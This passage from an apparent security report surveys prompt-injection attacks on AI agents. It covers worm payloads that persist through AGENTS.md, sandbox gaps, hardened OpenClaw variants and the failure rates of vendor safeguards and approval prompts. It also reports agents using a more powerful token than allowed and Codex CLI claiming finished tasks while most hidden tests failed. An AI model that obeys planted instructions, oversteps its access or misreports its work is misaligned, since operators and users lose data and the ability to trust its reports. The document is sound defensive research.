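Software also enforces command restriction, but an attack on AGENTS.md can bypass it because the restriction doesn't check the file tool. Li and colleagues found the reverse problem in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. These products place many checks in individual tools, so the shell could make a file change that the file tool had blocked. The shell could also access the network without the destination address check in the built-in web tool. Handing work to a sub-agent, a second agent that the first one starts, did not narrow access either. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent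 could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

These experiments tested whether a boundary holds, so they give no attack success rates. An assessor could build on them by picking an important resource, such as AGENTS.md or a folder of access keys, and listing every tool that can reach it, because a protection that covers one tool may leave the resource exposed through another.

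### A rules file compared with an enforced gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, set out to compare written rules directly with enforcement. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before running the experiment in October 2026. Such preregistration prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis after seeing the results.

The rules file was a one-page document of about 300 words in the project folder. The gate was a filter between the agent and a mock web service, and it contained no language model. It compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden ones, blocked any match and recorded the attempt. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts so they would not affect the comparison.

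Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode, which ran a DeepSeek model, each faced four temptations:

- The service refuses a request, but an old route marked "do not use" would complete the job.
- The agent's access token doesn't work, but a more powerful token and a destructive administrative function are within reach.
- Planted text tells the agent to send its token to another address.
- A file in the project recommends an invented software package that the task doesn't need.

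Each agent faced each temptation in five projects under three conditions: no rules file, the rules file, and a neutral file of similar length with no checkable rules. The gate applied only to the first three temptations because the fourth involved no web request.

With the gate in place, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked all 11 of their requests. In six of the 90 runs, the gate removed the planted text before the agent could read it, so those runs did not test whether the agent would follow it.

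The experiment cannot show whether the rules file made a difference. Dhuri had planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but a script error applied the gate to every run with the rules file and every run with no file. Only the 45 runs with the neutral file were ungated. The forbidden request reached the service in seven of them, and the service refused it in three of those seven. Each condition also had only 15 runs per temptation, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had set as the minimum for a verdict, so none of the hypotheses about these boundaries received one.

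One result suggests that the written rules may have had some effect. OpenCode found a powerful token and used it in all five runs without a file and in four of the five with the neutral file. With the rules file, which forbade using such credentials, it tried to use one in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked it. Five runs per condition are too few to confirm this, but the pattern resembles the AgentWorm results, in which written rules reduced failures without eliminating them.

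The rules file also lowered Codex CLI's score on a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, from 99.0% of hidden tests passed to 67.7%. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI had applied a rule about repeated requests to parts of the program where the task didn't call for it, which shows that a written rule depends on the model's interpretation even when there is no attacker. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported that it had completed the task although most of the hidden tests failed.

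The gate does not depend on interpretation, but it can only block what someone has thought to list. Its perfect record was guaranteed for the requests in this experiment and is not evidence of how the gate would handle a harmful request missing from the list.

### What the sandbox result depends on

No attack succeeded against the sandbox in 180 AgentWorm trials, which would ordinarily suggest a true success rate below about 2%. But the researchers ran only five trials for each combination of model, route and payload, and for any one combination, no successes in five trials would be compatible with a rate as high as 45%.

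Zhang and colleagues reply that more trials would not change the result, because the container discards every file write whatever the model does. This is true of the setup they tested, but it also means the result was fixed before the first trial. They measured persistence by reading AGENTS.md, a host file that the tools in the container could not change. The trials confirmed that the sandbox worked, but they could not show how often sandboxes fail in real deployments, where operators configure them differently.

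Whether a sandbox prevents an attack from persisting depends largely on whether the agent's real workspace is writable. Operators often want an agent's work to last after a session ends, and they can do this by mounting a host folder in the container with write access. If that folder contains AGENTS.md, the attacker's instructions can reach the real file and return in the next session, even though the sandbox still protects the rest of the machine. The AgentWorm experiments did not test this arrangement.

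An operator can check for this problem by asking the sandboxed agent to add a harmless marker line to AGENTS.md, ending the session, and looking at the file on the host. If the line is there, the sandbox will not stop this kind of infection. One remedy is to keep the instruction files outside the writable folder or mount them as read-only.

The sandbox also does not protect data that the agent can already send out. Suppose a support agent reads customers' emails and writes replies, and its tools run in a well-configured sandbox. An attacker sends an email that gets the agent to include another customer's details in a reply. The agent is allowed to read those details and send the reply, so it does nothing that the sandbox forbids. The leak happens within one session, so discarding the container afterwards does not undo it.

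The worm might also spread a little within a conversation, because an agent that has just read the instructions could repeat them to others there. The propagation test used a new channel, so it would not have counted this spread.

### How many instances would need a sandbox

A sandboxed instance that cannot catch the worm also cannot pass it on, so each one slightly protects the others. Zhang and colleagues do not calculate how many sandboxes it would take to stop an outbreak. The calculation below is new and uses the formulas from their model of the spread.

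In the model, each infected agent has five contacts per cycle and infects each vulnerable contact with probability 0.63. It therefore infects 5 × 0.63 = 3.15 others per cycle if everyone is vulnerable. Operators clean a share *c* of infected agents in each cycle, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. If a share *s* of all instances is sandboxed, only 1 − *s* of the contacts are vulnerable. The number of infections then stays level when

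[1 + 3.15 × (1 − *s*)] × (1 − *c*) = 1

The first bracket is the growth from new infections and the second is the share that remains after cleaning. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = 1 − *c* / [3.15 × (1 − *c*)]

To stop the spread, operators must sandbox about 98% of instances if they clean 5% of infections per cycle, or about 68% if they clean half. None of the public configurations of running systems that the researchers examined had the sandbox on.

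The calculation assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other and that sandboxed instances are spread evenly among them. But real agents belong to particular groups and channels. If the unsandboxed ones tend to share channels, the worm could keep spreading among them even when the overall share of sandboxed instances is above the threshold.

The number of contacts is also an assumption rather than a measurement, and it makes a large difference when cleaning is frequent:

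| Contacts per cycle | Sandboxed share needed if 5% of infections are cleaned | Sandboxed share needed if half are cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | None |
| 2 | 96% | 21% |
| 5 | 98% | 68% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% |

The formula assumes operators can clean an agent in the same cycle it becomes infected. If they can't clean new infections until the next cycle, the threshold for five contacts rises from 68% to about 84% when operators clean half of the infections, but the 98% figure hardly changes.

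In the same model, written rules would do little against an outbreak. With the strictest rules, the success rate of 0.37 still gives 1.85 new infections per infected agent per cycle. At 5% cleaning, the share of agents infected in the long run would fall only from about 96% to about 95%.

Real spread would probably be slower than in the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary channels are full of other messages, that people may notice a suspicious request, and that platforms may cut or filter the text. But cleaning may be harder than the model assumes. In the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, deleting a memory file left a copy of its text in the session transcript, and all three loaded forged transcript entries as user messages when someone resumed a session.

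### Other hardening experiments on OpenClaw

Other studies have tested hardened versions of OpenClaw against a wider range of attacks than AgentWorm. In the largest comparison, *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), Niu, Qu and colleagues ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, each with five models. SeClaw is a security-focused variant of OpenClaw with a Docker sandbox, audits of skills and memory, checks on inputs and outputs, and several other defences. The researchers planted fake credentials in each agent's workspace and searched nine output channels for them. They also checked whether tampering survived a restart and whether planted text changed the agent's actions.

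The table gives the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded, both averaged over all five models and for Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw, average | SeClaw, average | OpenClaw with Opus 4.6 | SeClaw with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious add-ons | 68.0% | 24.8% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| Tampering with memory or configuration | 55.7% | 45.3% | 10.0% | 31.7% |
| Leaking credentials | 42.6% | 30.5% | 8.2% | 17.1% |
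| Indirect prompt injection | 53.6% | 45.0% | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| All tasks | 53.5% | 34.9% | 21.9% | 20.9% |

SeClaw's advantage is greatest against malicious add-ons, and much of that advantage comes from not loading the plugins included in some OpenClaw skills. Plugin code runs inside the gateway without passing through the model. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was in use, but never on SeClaw. People who rely on such plugins cannot use this protection.

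With Opus 4.6, hardening made attacks through add-ons succeed much less often but the other three types succeed more often, so the overall success rate barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the same pattern, and the success rate of indirect prompt injections against it rose from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues attribute the rise to SeClaw's structured tool calls. On OpenClaw the model wrote a notification as free text and could leave a credential out, while on SeClaw it had to fill in required fields and sometimes put the credential there. GPT-5.4 had been leaking credentials in free text, and the overall success rate of attacks against it fell from 70% to 22% with SeClaw. An operator therefore cannot assume that hardening tested with one model will help another.

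The researchers also estimated the effect of individual defences by comparing OpenClaw and SeClaw on the attacks that each defence targets:

| Defence in SeClaw | Attacks it targets | Fall in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of skill content | Malicious plugins and scripts | 66 |
| Limits on skill privileges | Hidden instructions in skills | 28 |
| Separation of task contexts | Credentials carried from one task to another | 14 |
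| Detection of leaks in output | All credential leaks | 12 |
| Authorization of actions | All indirect prompt injections | 9 |
| Cleaning of input by a guard model | Three kinds of indirect prompt injection | 6 |
| Checks on memory, with rollback | Tampering with memory | 1 |

Nobody turned on one defence while keeping the rest of the system the same, so these figures don't measure the effect of any single setting. The 66 points for the skill audit, for example, come mostly from the missing plugin loader. The low figures are still informative, because attacks on memory succeeded almost as often with SeClaw's memory checks running as without them.

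NemoClaw separates the gateway from the program that runs the tools, but its overall rate was only 1.8 points lower than OpenClaw's. This separation and SeClaw's sandbox did much less against tampering than the sandbox in the AgentWorm tests, possibly because of where the boundaries lie. The AgentWorm sandbox kept AGENTS.md outside the container, where the tools could not reach it. When Pirch and colleagues examined NemoClaw, the whole agent was inside one sandbox. A sandbox like this protects the host machine, but an injection can still change any memory or instructions stored inside it.

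*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested policy checks and filters on the actions that models propose. The checks and filters lowered the probability of compromise by 10 percentage points. The average score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.93 to 0.89, and the typical delay rose from 420 to 468 milliseconds.

In the same study, the number of agents had a much larger effect. The probability of compromise was 24% with one agent and 86% with seven, when any one of them could trigger an action. This is close to the 85% expected from seven independent chances of 24% each. If an operator runs several agents together, requiring more than one to agree on an action could therefore matter more than the filters.

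Products built on OpenClaw can also differ greatly in how often attacks succeed, even when they run the same model. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 tests on six of them. With Kimi-K2.5, attempts to move from one machine to others on the network succeeded in 8% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on KimiClaw, a hosted version. KimiClaw adds a filter that rejects user messages containing certain sensitive terms, but the filter doesn't check what the agent does later. The study compared whole products without switching protections on and off, so it cannot show which difference between OpenClaw and KimiClaw caused the gap.

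Zhang and colleagues also adapted their worm to Hermes Agent, another open-source agent. Hermes scans skills for dangerous patterns before installing them and loads a skill's full text only when the agent asks for it. The scanner blocked the original payloads in every attempt. After the researchers rewrote them, all three passed without a warning, and the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the same route and model on OpenClaw.

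## Measuring what still gets through when protections are on

The hardened versions of OpenClaw differed from the original in many ways at once, so nobody could tell how much any single protection contributed. A red-team test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, can measure this if the testers run the same scenarios with the protection off and then on. Anthropic publishes paired results of this kind for its agents. They help show what a persistent attacker can still achieve, but they are easy to misread.

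### How to run the comparison

The tester first writes down the threat model. For an agent that answers customers' emails, the attacker might be able to send it messages and want another customer's address. The tester fills the accounts with invented data, plants the attack where the agent will find it, and gives the agent an ordinary task. The tester runs the test twice, changing only the protection and keeping the model, harness version, tools and task the same.

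The tester also fixes the number of tries in advance, because stopping at a convenient moment can make either result look better. A program should check whether the invented address left the account. It also helps to record whether the agent finished its ordinary task, since an agent that refuses all work would have a perfect security score.

The attacker must be able to adapt both when protections are on and when they are off. If a red-teamer spends a week refining attacks on the unprotected agent and then replays them against the protected one, some will fail only because she wrote them without the protection in mind. A real attacker would rewrite them, so she should get as much time and as many tries against the protected agent as against the unprotected one.

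Finally, the tester reports the success rate per attempt separately from the rate per scenario. A protection can lower the per-attempt rate substantially without changing the per-scenario rate. The attacker then needs more tries but still succeeds in the same scenarios.

### What Anthropic has reported for Claude

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's figures for Claude go back several models and separate the model's own resistance to attacks from the effect of added safeguards.

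Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes testing Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each browser environment. 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with its original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards barely helped this model, so an assessor needs to know which version of a safeguard was running as well as whether it was on. Anthropic says that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk.

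In February 2026 Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 as a computer-use agent, which operates a graphical desktop by viewing the screen and clicking. VentureBeat reported from the system card that a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If this one did too, the safeguards stopped the attacker in three more scenarios, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

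Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares several models on coding, computer-use and browser tasks. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers. Anthropic tested two safeguards. Its probes inspect what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, and flag apparent injections before the model acts on them. Auto mode combines the probes with its action classifier. The table gives the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

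| Model and task | Tries per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
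| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

"Safeguards on" means probes in the coding and computer-use rows and auto mode in the browser rows. Safeguards had a much larger effect in the browser, which may be because of the additional classifier. But the browser attackers also had only 10 tries, compared with 200 in the other tests, and nobody ran the browser test with probes alone.

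In coding, the probes reduced both rates. In computer use with Opus 4.8, they cut successful attempts by more than a quarter, yet the attacker succeeded in eight scenarios with the probes on and seven with them off. The extra scenario is probably noise, but this test provides no evidence that the probes fully protected any scenario against an attacker with 200 tries.

Without safeguards, extended thinking lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% of attempts in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. More capable models were not always harder to attack. In the browser, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and in 0.93% against Sonnet 5. An operator who changes the model or its reasoning setting therefore needs to measure attack success again.

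Comparisons between different cards are less reliable. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, while according to the later card, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 38 of 40 coding scenarios when thinking was off. The newer model may have been far more vulnerable to attack, but a change in the attacker or the scenarios could produce the same pattern.

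Even within one card, the attacker may be better tuned to one model than another. Gray Swan tuned the coding attacker on an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then used it on the latest ones. If Opus 4.8 was in that earlier set, the test was harder for it than for Opus 5. An attacker tuned to Opus 5 and its probes might also break more than four scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem elsewhere in the card, warning that results for one of Google's models are not directly comparable because contestants developed the attacks partly against it.

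In other respects the tests favour the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact deployment, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. It also chose the browser scenarios so that the agent always saw the planted text. This sets the first factor in the formula for the README attack, the probability that the agent reads the content, to 1.

### Which safeguards a developer has to add

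Many Anthropic products run the probes, and some offer auto mode, including all those that use its Chrome connectors. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, always runs the probes, even when the user hasn't chosen auto mode. Anthropic switched the probes off only to measure the model without safeguards.

The card's browser results therefore cover the weakest and strongest settings but omit a common one, Cowork with Opus 5 and without auto mode. The attack success rate for that setting is presumably between 0% and 3.70%.

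A developer who uses the model through Anthropic's API and writes her own harness gets the benefit of the model's training, but not necessarily the probes or the action classifier. Until she has added and tested her own safeguards, the "safeguards off" columns describe her agent better than the zeros do. Those safeguards would need to screen tool results before they reach the model and check tool calls before they run, in addition to any sandbox or network limit.

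OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that OpenAI runs itself, monitoring all tool use in its external deployment of the model for misaligned behaviour. The monitoring looks for agents that overstep their instructions for any reason. OpenAI publishes no figure for how many injections it catches, so developers cannot adjust the attack success rate to account for it.

### Why repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts

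If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. At that rate, the formula gives 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the observed rates were 33.6% and 63%.

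The same gap appears in the other tests. Each prediction below starts from the average success rate for a single attempt.

| Test | One attempt | Number of tries | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
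| Opus 5, browser, safeguards off | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, safeguards off | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, probes on | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 10% |

The most likely explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success in one scenario and no chance in another, the average is 5%, and the formula predicts a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. The actual chance is 88% in the first scenario and zero in the second, which averages 44%. Extra tries don't help where the attack cannot work, and they add little where it has already succeeded. Applying the formula to an average success rate therefore gives too high a result whenever rates vary between scenarios.

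A simple mixture reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly if each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. Under these assumptions, the average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%, and attackers break 34% of scenarios within 10 attempts and 63% within 100.

This does not prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, 100 attempts on a scenario will all fail about 90% of the time, and other mixtures of success rates across scenarios would also fit three data points. The attempts may also resemble one another, and similar attempts tend to fail together. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which many successful attacks could be one attack repeated, and in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

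The average attack success rate can understate or overstate the risk to a particular operator. In the computer-use test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5, or 0.54%. All 15 successes were in the same scenario, where the rate was therefore 7.5% (15 of 200). If a company's agent did that kind of work, an attacker would need about 13 tries on average, not the 187 that the overall rate implies. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. Operators therefore have good reason to build test scenarios from the tasks their agents really do.

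### What no successes in 129 scenarios means

The Decoder covered the browser result under the hopeful headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but a test of 129 scenarios cannot establish that the rate of successful attacks is zero.

Let *q* be the true share of scenarios that the attacker could break within ten tries. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the chance of breaking none of them would be (1 − *q*)^129. This chance falls to 5% when

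*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

A true rate of 2.3%, or about one scenario in 43, would still produce a clean result one time in 20. The usual two-sided 95% confidence interval uses a cut-off of 2.5% rather than 5%, which raises the upper limit to 2.8%.

The ten attempts in each scenario share the same page, task and tools, so they are not independent evidence about other scenarios. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would make the limit too low, at about 0.2%. Anthropic got the same result when it repeated the test without extended thinking, but this does not double the sample because the 129 scenarios were the same. To bring the limit below 1%, testers would need about 300 different scenarios without a single successful attack.

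The calculation accounts only for bad luck in sampling, not for attacks that nobody has thought of or websites unlike those in the test. The card also doesn't make clear whether the red-teamers could practise against auto mode. The result does show a large improvement on the same scenarios, since the same kind of attack had succeeded in 81 of the 129 with Opus 4.8 and no safeguards.

### What an attack costs

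Lowering the success rate makes attacks more expensive. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and he continues until one works. He always pays for the first attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and he is back where he started. His expected total cost *E* is therefore

*E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = *c*/*p*

If *p* falls tenfold, every attacker's expected cost rises tenfold. Whether this stops an attacker depends on how high the cost was before the increase. The example below compares a program that costs five cents per attempt with a person whose attempts each take half an hour and cost $25. These figures are illustrative assumptions.

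| Attacker | Expected cost at *p* = 5% | Expected cost at *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, $0.05 per attempt | $1 | $10 |
| By hand, $25 per attempt | $500 | $5,000 |

If the stolen data is worth $1,000, the attacker working by hand makes a profit at a 5% success rate but not at 0.5%. The automated attacker profits at both rates and would break even at one success in 20,000 attempts.

An operator can defend better against an automated attacker by limiting the number of attempts. If the operator notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and then blocks the attacker, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is *p*/[*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*], where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When the operator notices 2% of failures, the attacker succeeds 72% of the time if *p* is 5%, but only 20% of the time if *p* is 0.5%. Without detection, the attacker would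 eventually succeed in both cases. A more resistant model therefore helps much more when the operator reads the logs.

Some attackers only need to plant their text once. Anthropic notes that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack succeeds against 0.5% of them, that one page compromises 50 agents. Each operator sees at most one failed attempt, so nobody has a reason to raise an alarm. Since many agents run the same model with the same settings, the real number could also be close to zero or in the thousands, depending on whether the text works on a common configuration.

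The expected cost has the same weakness as the repeated-attempt formula when scenarios differ. An attacker who can choose targets will look for those where *p* is highest, but one who has to attack a particular company may never succeed, however many attempts he makes.

### Adaptive attacks and public competitions

Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can greatly overstate how well it works. They took 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers) and tuned their attacks to each one, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human effort. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the developers of the majority had originally reported attack success rates close to zero.

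Those defences relied on training, prompting or filtering, so the finding does not apply to sandboxes. But a low attack success rate against a classifier is weak evidence until someone has tried to beat that specific classifier. Anthropic cites the study in the Opus 5 card as its reason for using adaptive tests.

Public competitions get more people looking for attacks. Anthropic says that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3%, succeeded. The organisers turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark and found that nearly every agent exhibited most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 tries.

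Several later Claude releases reached or approached the maximum score on that benchmark, and Anthropic stopped reporting it. A newer benchmark comes from a competition on indirect prompt injection that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers. It has 28 scenarios in which the attacker tries to steal data, destroy it, take over the system or move money. The organisers removed duplicates from the contestants' successful attacks and chose 1,130 that also worked on other models.

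On this benchmark, an attacker with 15 tries succeeds against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Opus 4.8 in 5.5% and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. A single try against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds 3.1% of the time, which is more often than 15 tries against Opus 5. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards.

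The contestants adapted their attacks, but the benchmark replays a fixed selection of them. Choosing attacks that work on several models makes the test demanding, but it also favours general attacks over ones that exploit a weakness specific to one model. An attacker who knows which model a company uses would look for those specific weaknesses. Developers can also train against well-known attacks, so such a benchmark probably becomes less informative with each new model.

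### Testing the harness along with the model

These attacks ran through a harness, and another harness might have given different results, as KimiClaw and OpenClaw did with the same model.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that can separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. It runs the same tasks on three harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw) with a choice of twelve models. The agents use real tools on prepared inboxes, web pages and virtual bank accounts. Their files and memory persist between steps, so an attack can plant something in memory and use it later. This can't happen in simpler tests, where mock tools return prepared answers and nothing changes.

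Each task is classified under one of five sources of risk and one of seven kinds of harm, which gives 35 possible pairs. The sources are the user's own messages, outside content, compromised add-ons, contaminated memory, and failures of the agent that need no attacker. Contaminated memory can be either the aim of an attack or its starting point, so testing only whether a web page can alter the agent's memory doesn't show what the agent would do with a memory that someone had already altered.

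AgentCanary also separately scores whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the attack, and whether it completed the user's task, which a single success rate mixes together. Agents often avoided harm without recognising the attack. This is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because the agent may have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions, and a more capable model might succeed. The most damaging attacks worked through persistent state or long chains of steps, so a test that ends after one task would miss them.

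An operator can apply the same idea on a small scale by testing the model in the harness that will run it, with its real tools and settings, and repeating the test when either changes. A system card can help her choose a model, but it cannot replace that test.

### Comparing vendors

OpenAI reports that in its own automated test, GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) went from resisting 96.23% of attack queries to resisting 99.79%. The attacker's success rate per query therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, and the expected number of queries for one success rose from about 27 to about 476. But OpenAI used the same automated red-teaming approach to train the model, so Astra may do better on this test than against an unfamiliar attacker.

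The other result, from Gray Swan, is less favorable. With safeguards enabled, attackers succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't report a result with the safeguards off, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement a developer would keep without them.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition and Anthropic's used 1,130. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% in OpenAI's test and 20.0% in Anthropic's, which shows how much the choice of attacks, and perhaps the safeguards in place, can change one model's result. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in the same test, while Astra's was about a third, which is rough evidence that Opus 5 resists these attacks better.

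Late in 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models, including the newer Opus 5.5, close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at the other end, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron and Kimi are both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

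Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed some of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, whose model nevertheless came last for prompt injection. A more serious limitation is that Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests and the outside test of Astra also rely on Gray Swan's attacks. If Gray Swan's contestants and tools miss the same kind of attack, most of the published figures won't account for it.

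When a vendor publishes no figures, an outside tracker can still show how well the model resists a common set of attacks. It cannot show what the vendor's own safeguards add, whether they still help after 200 attempts, or which kinds of task remain weak. Rates for current models range from 2.3% to 94.3%, so an operator cannot sensibly assume an average. The missing figures matter most to someone who runs an open-weight model on her own machines, because no vendor's classifier screens the text the model reads unless she installs one.

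## Approval prompts and automatic reviewers

A permission prompt makes the harness wait for an answer, even if the model has read an attacker's instructions. The protection depends on the person answering. If she approves a planted command along with forty routine ones, the prompt doesn't stop the attack. Several coding agents now let a second model answer in the user's place. There are figures for both human and model reviewers in Claude Code, though most come from its vendor.

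### The choices in a coding agent

Claude Code's permission modes differ in what the agent may do without asking. The table describes five of them, based on Anthropic's November 2026 documentation.

| Mode | What runs without review | Who decides about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files and running read-only commands | The user, one action at a time |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands inside the project | The user |
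| Auto | Reading files and editing most files in the project | A classifier |
| Don't ask | The same as Manual, plus whatever the user's allow rules cover | Nobody; the harness refuses |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Nobody |

The agent also has a plan mode, in which it researches a task and proposes a plan for the user to approve before it edits anything.

In bypass mode, deny rules still apply, and the user still has to approve a few drastic deletions, such as removing their home folder. The mode otherwise offers no protection against injections, and Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access. Administrators can disable bypass mode or auto mode for everyone through managed settings. Codex and Cursor also offer one mode with automatic review and another without it.

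### How often people approve

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

These rates don't prove that people are careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one of the 100 prompts in a session is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and someone who approves without reading approves 100%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is stronger evidence of carelessness, but it is still only suggestive, since a plan gives people more to disagree with.

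Many users have also set the agent to skip some prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. An assessor who finds a laptop in Manual mode should therefore check which commands still trigger a prompt.

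### The study with 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

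The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, which is enough to calculate how many both blocked and how many neither blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

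Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode for every command would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but if people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50, part of the decline comes from a change in which testers were answering.

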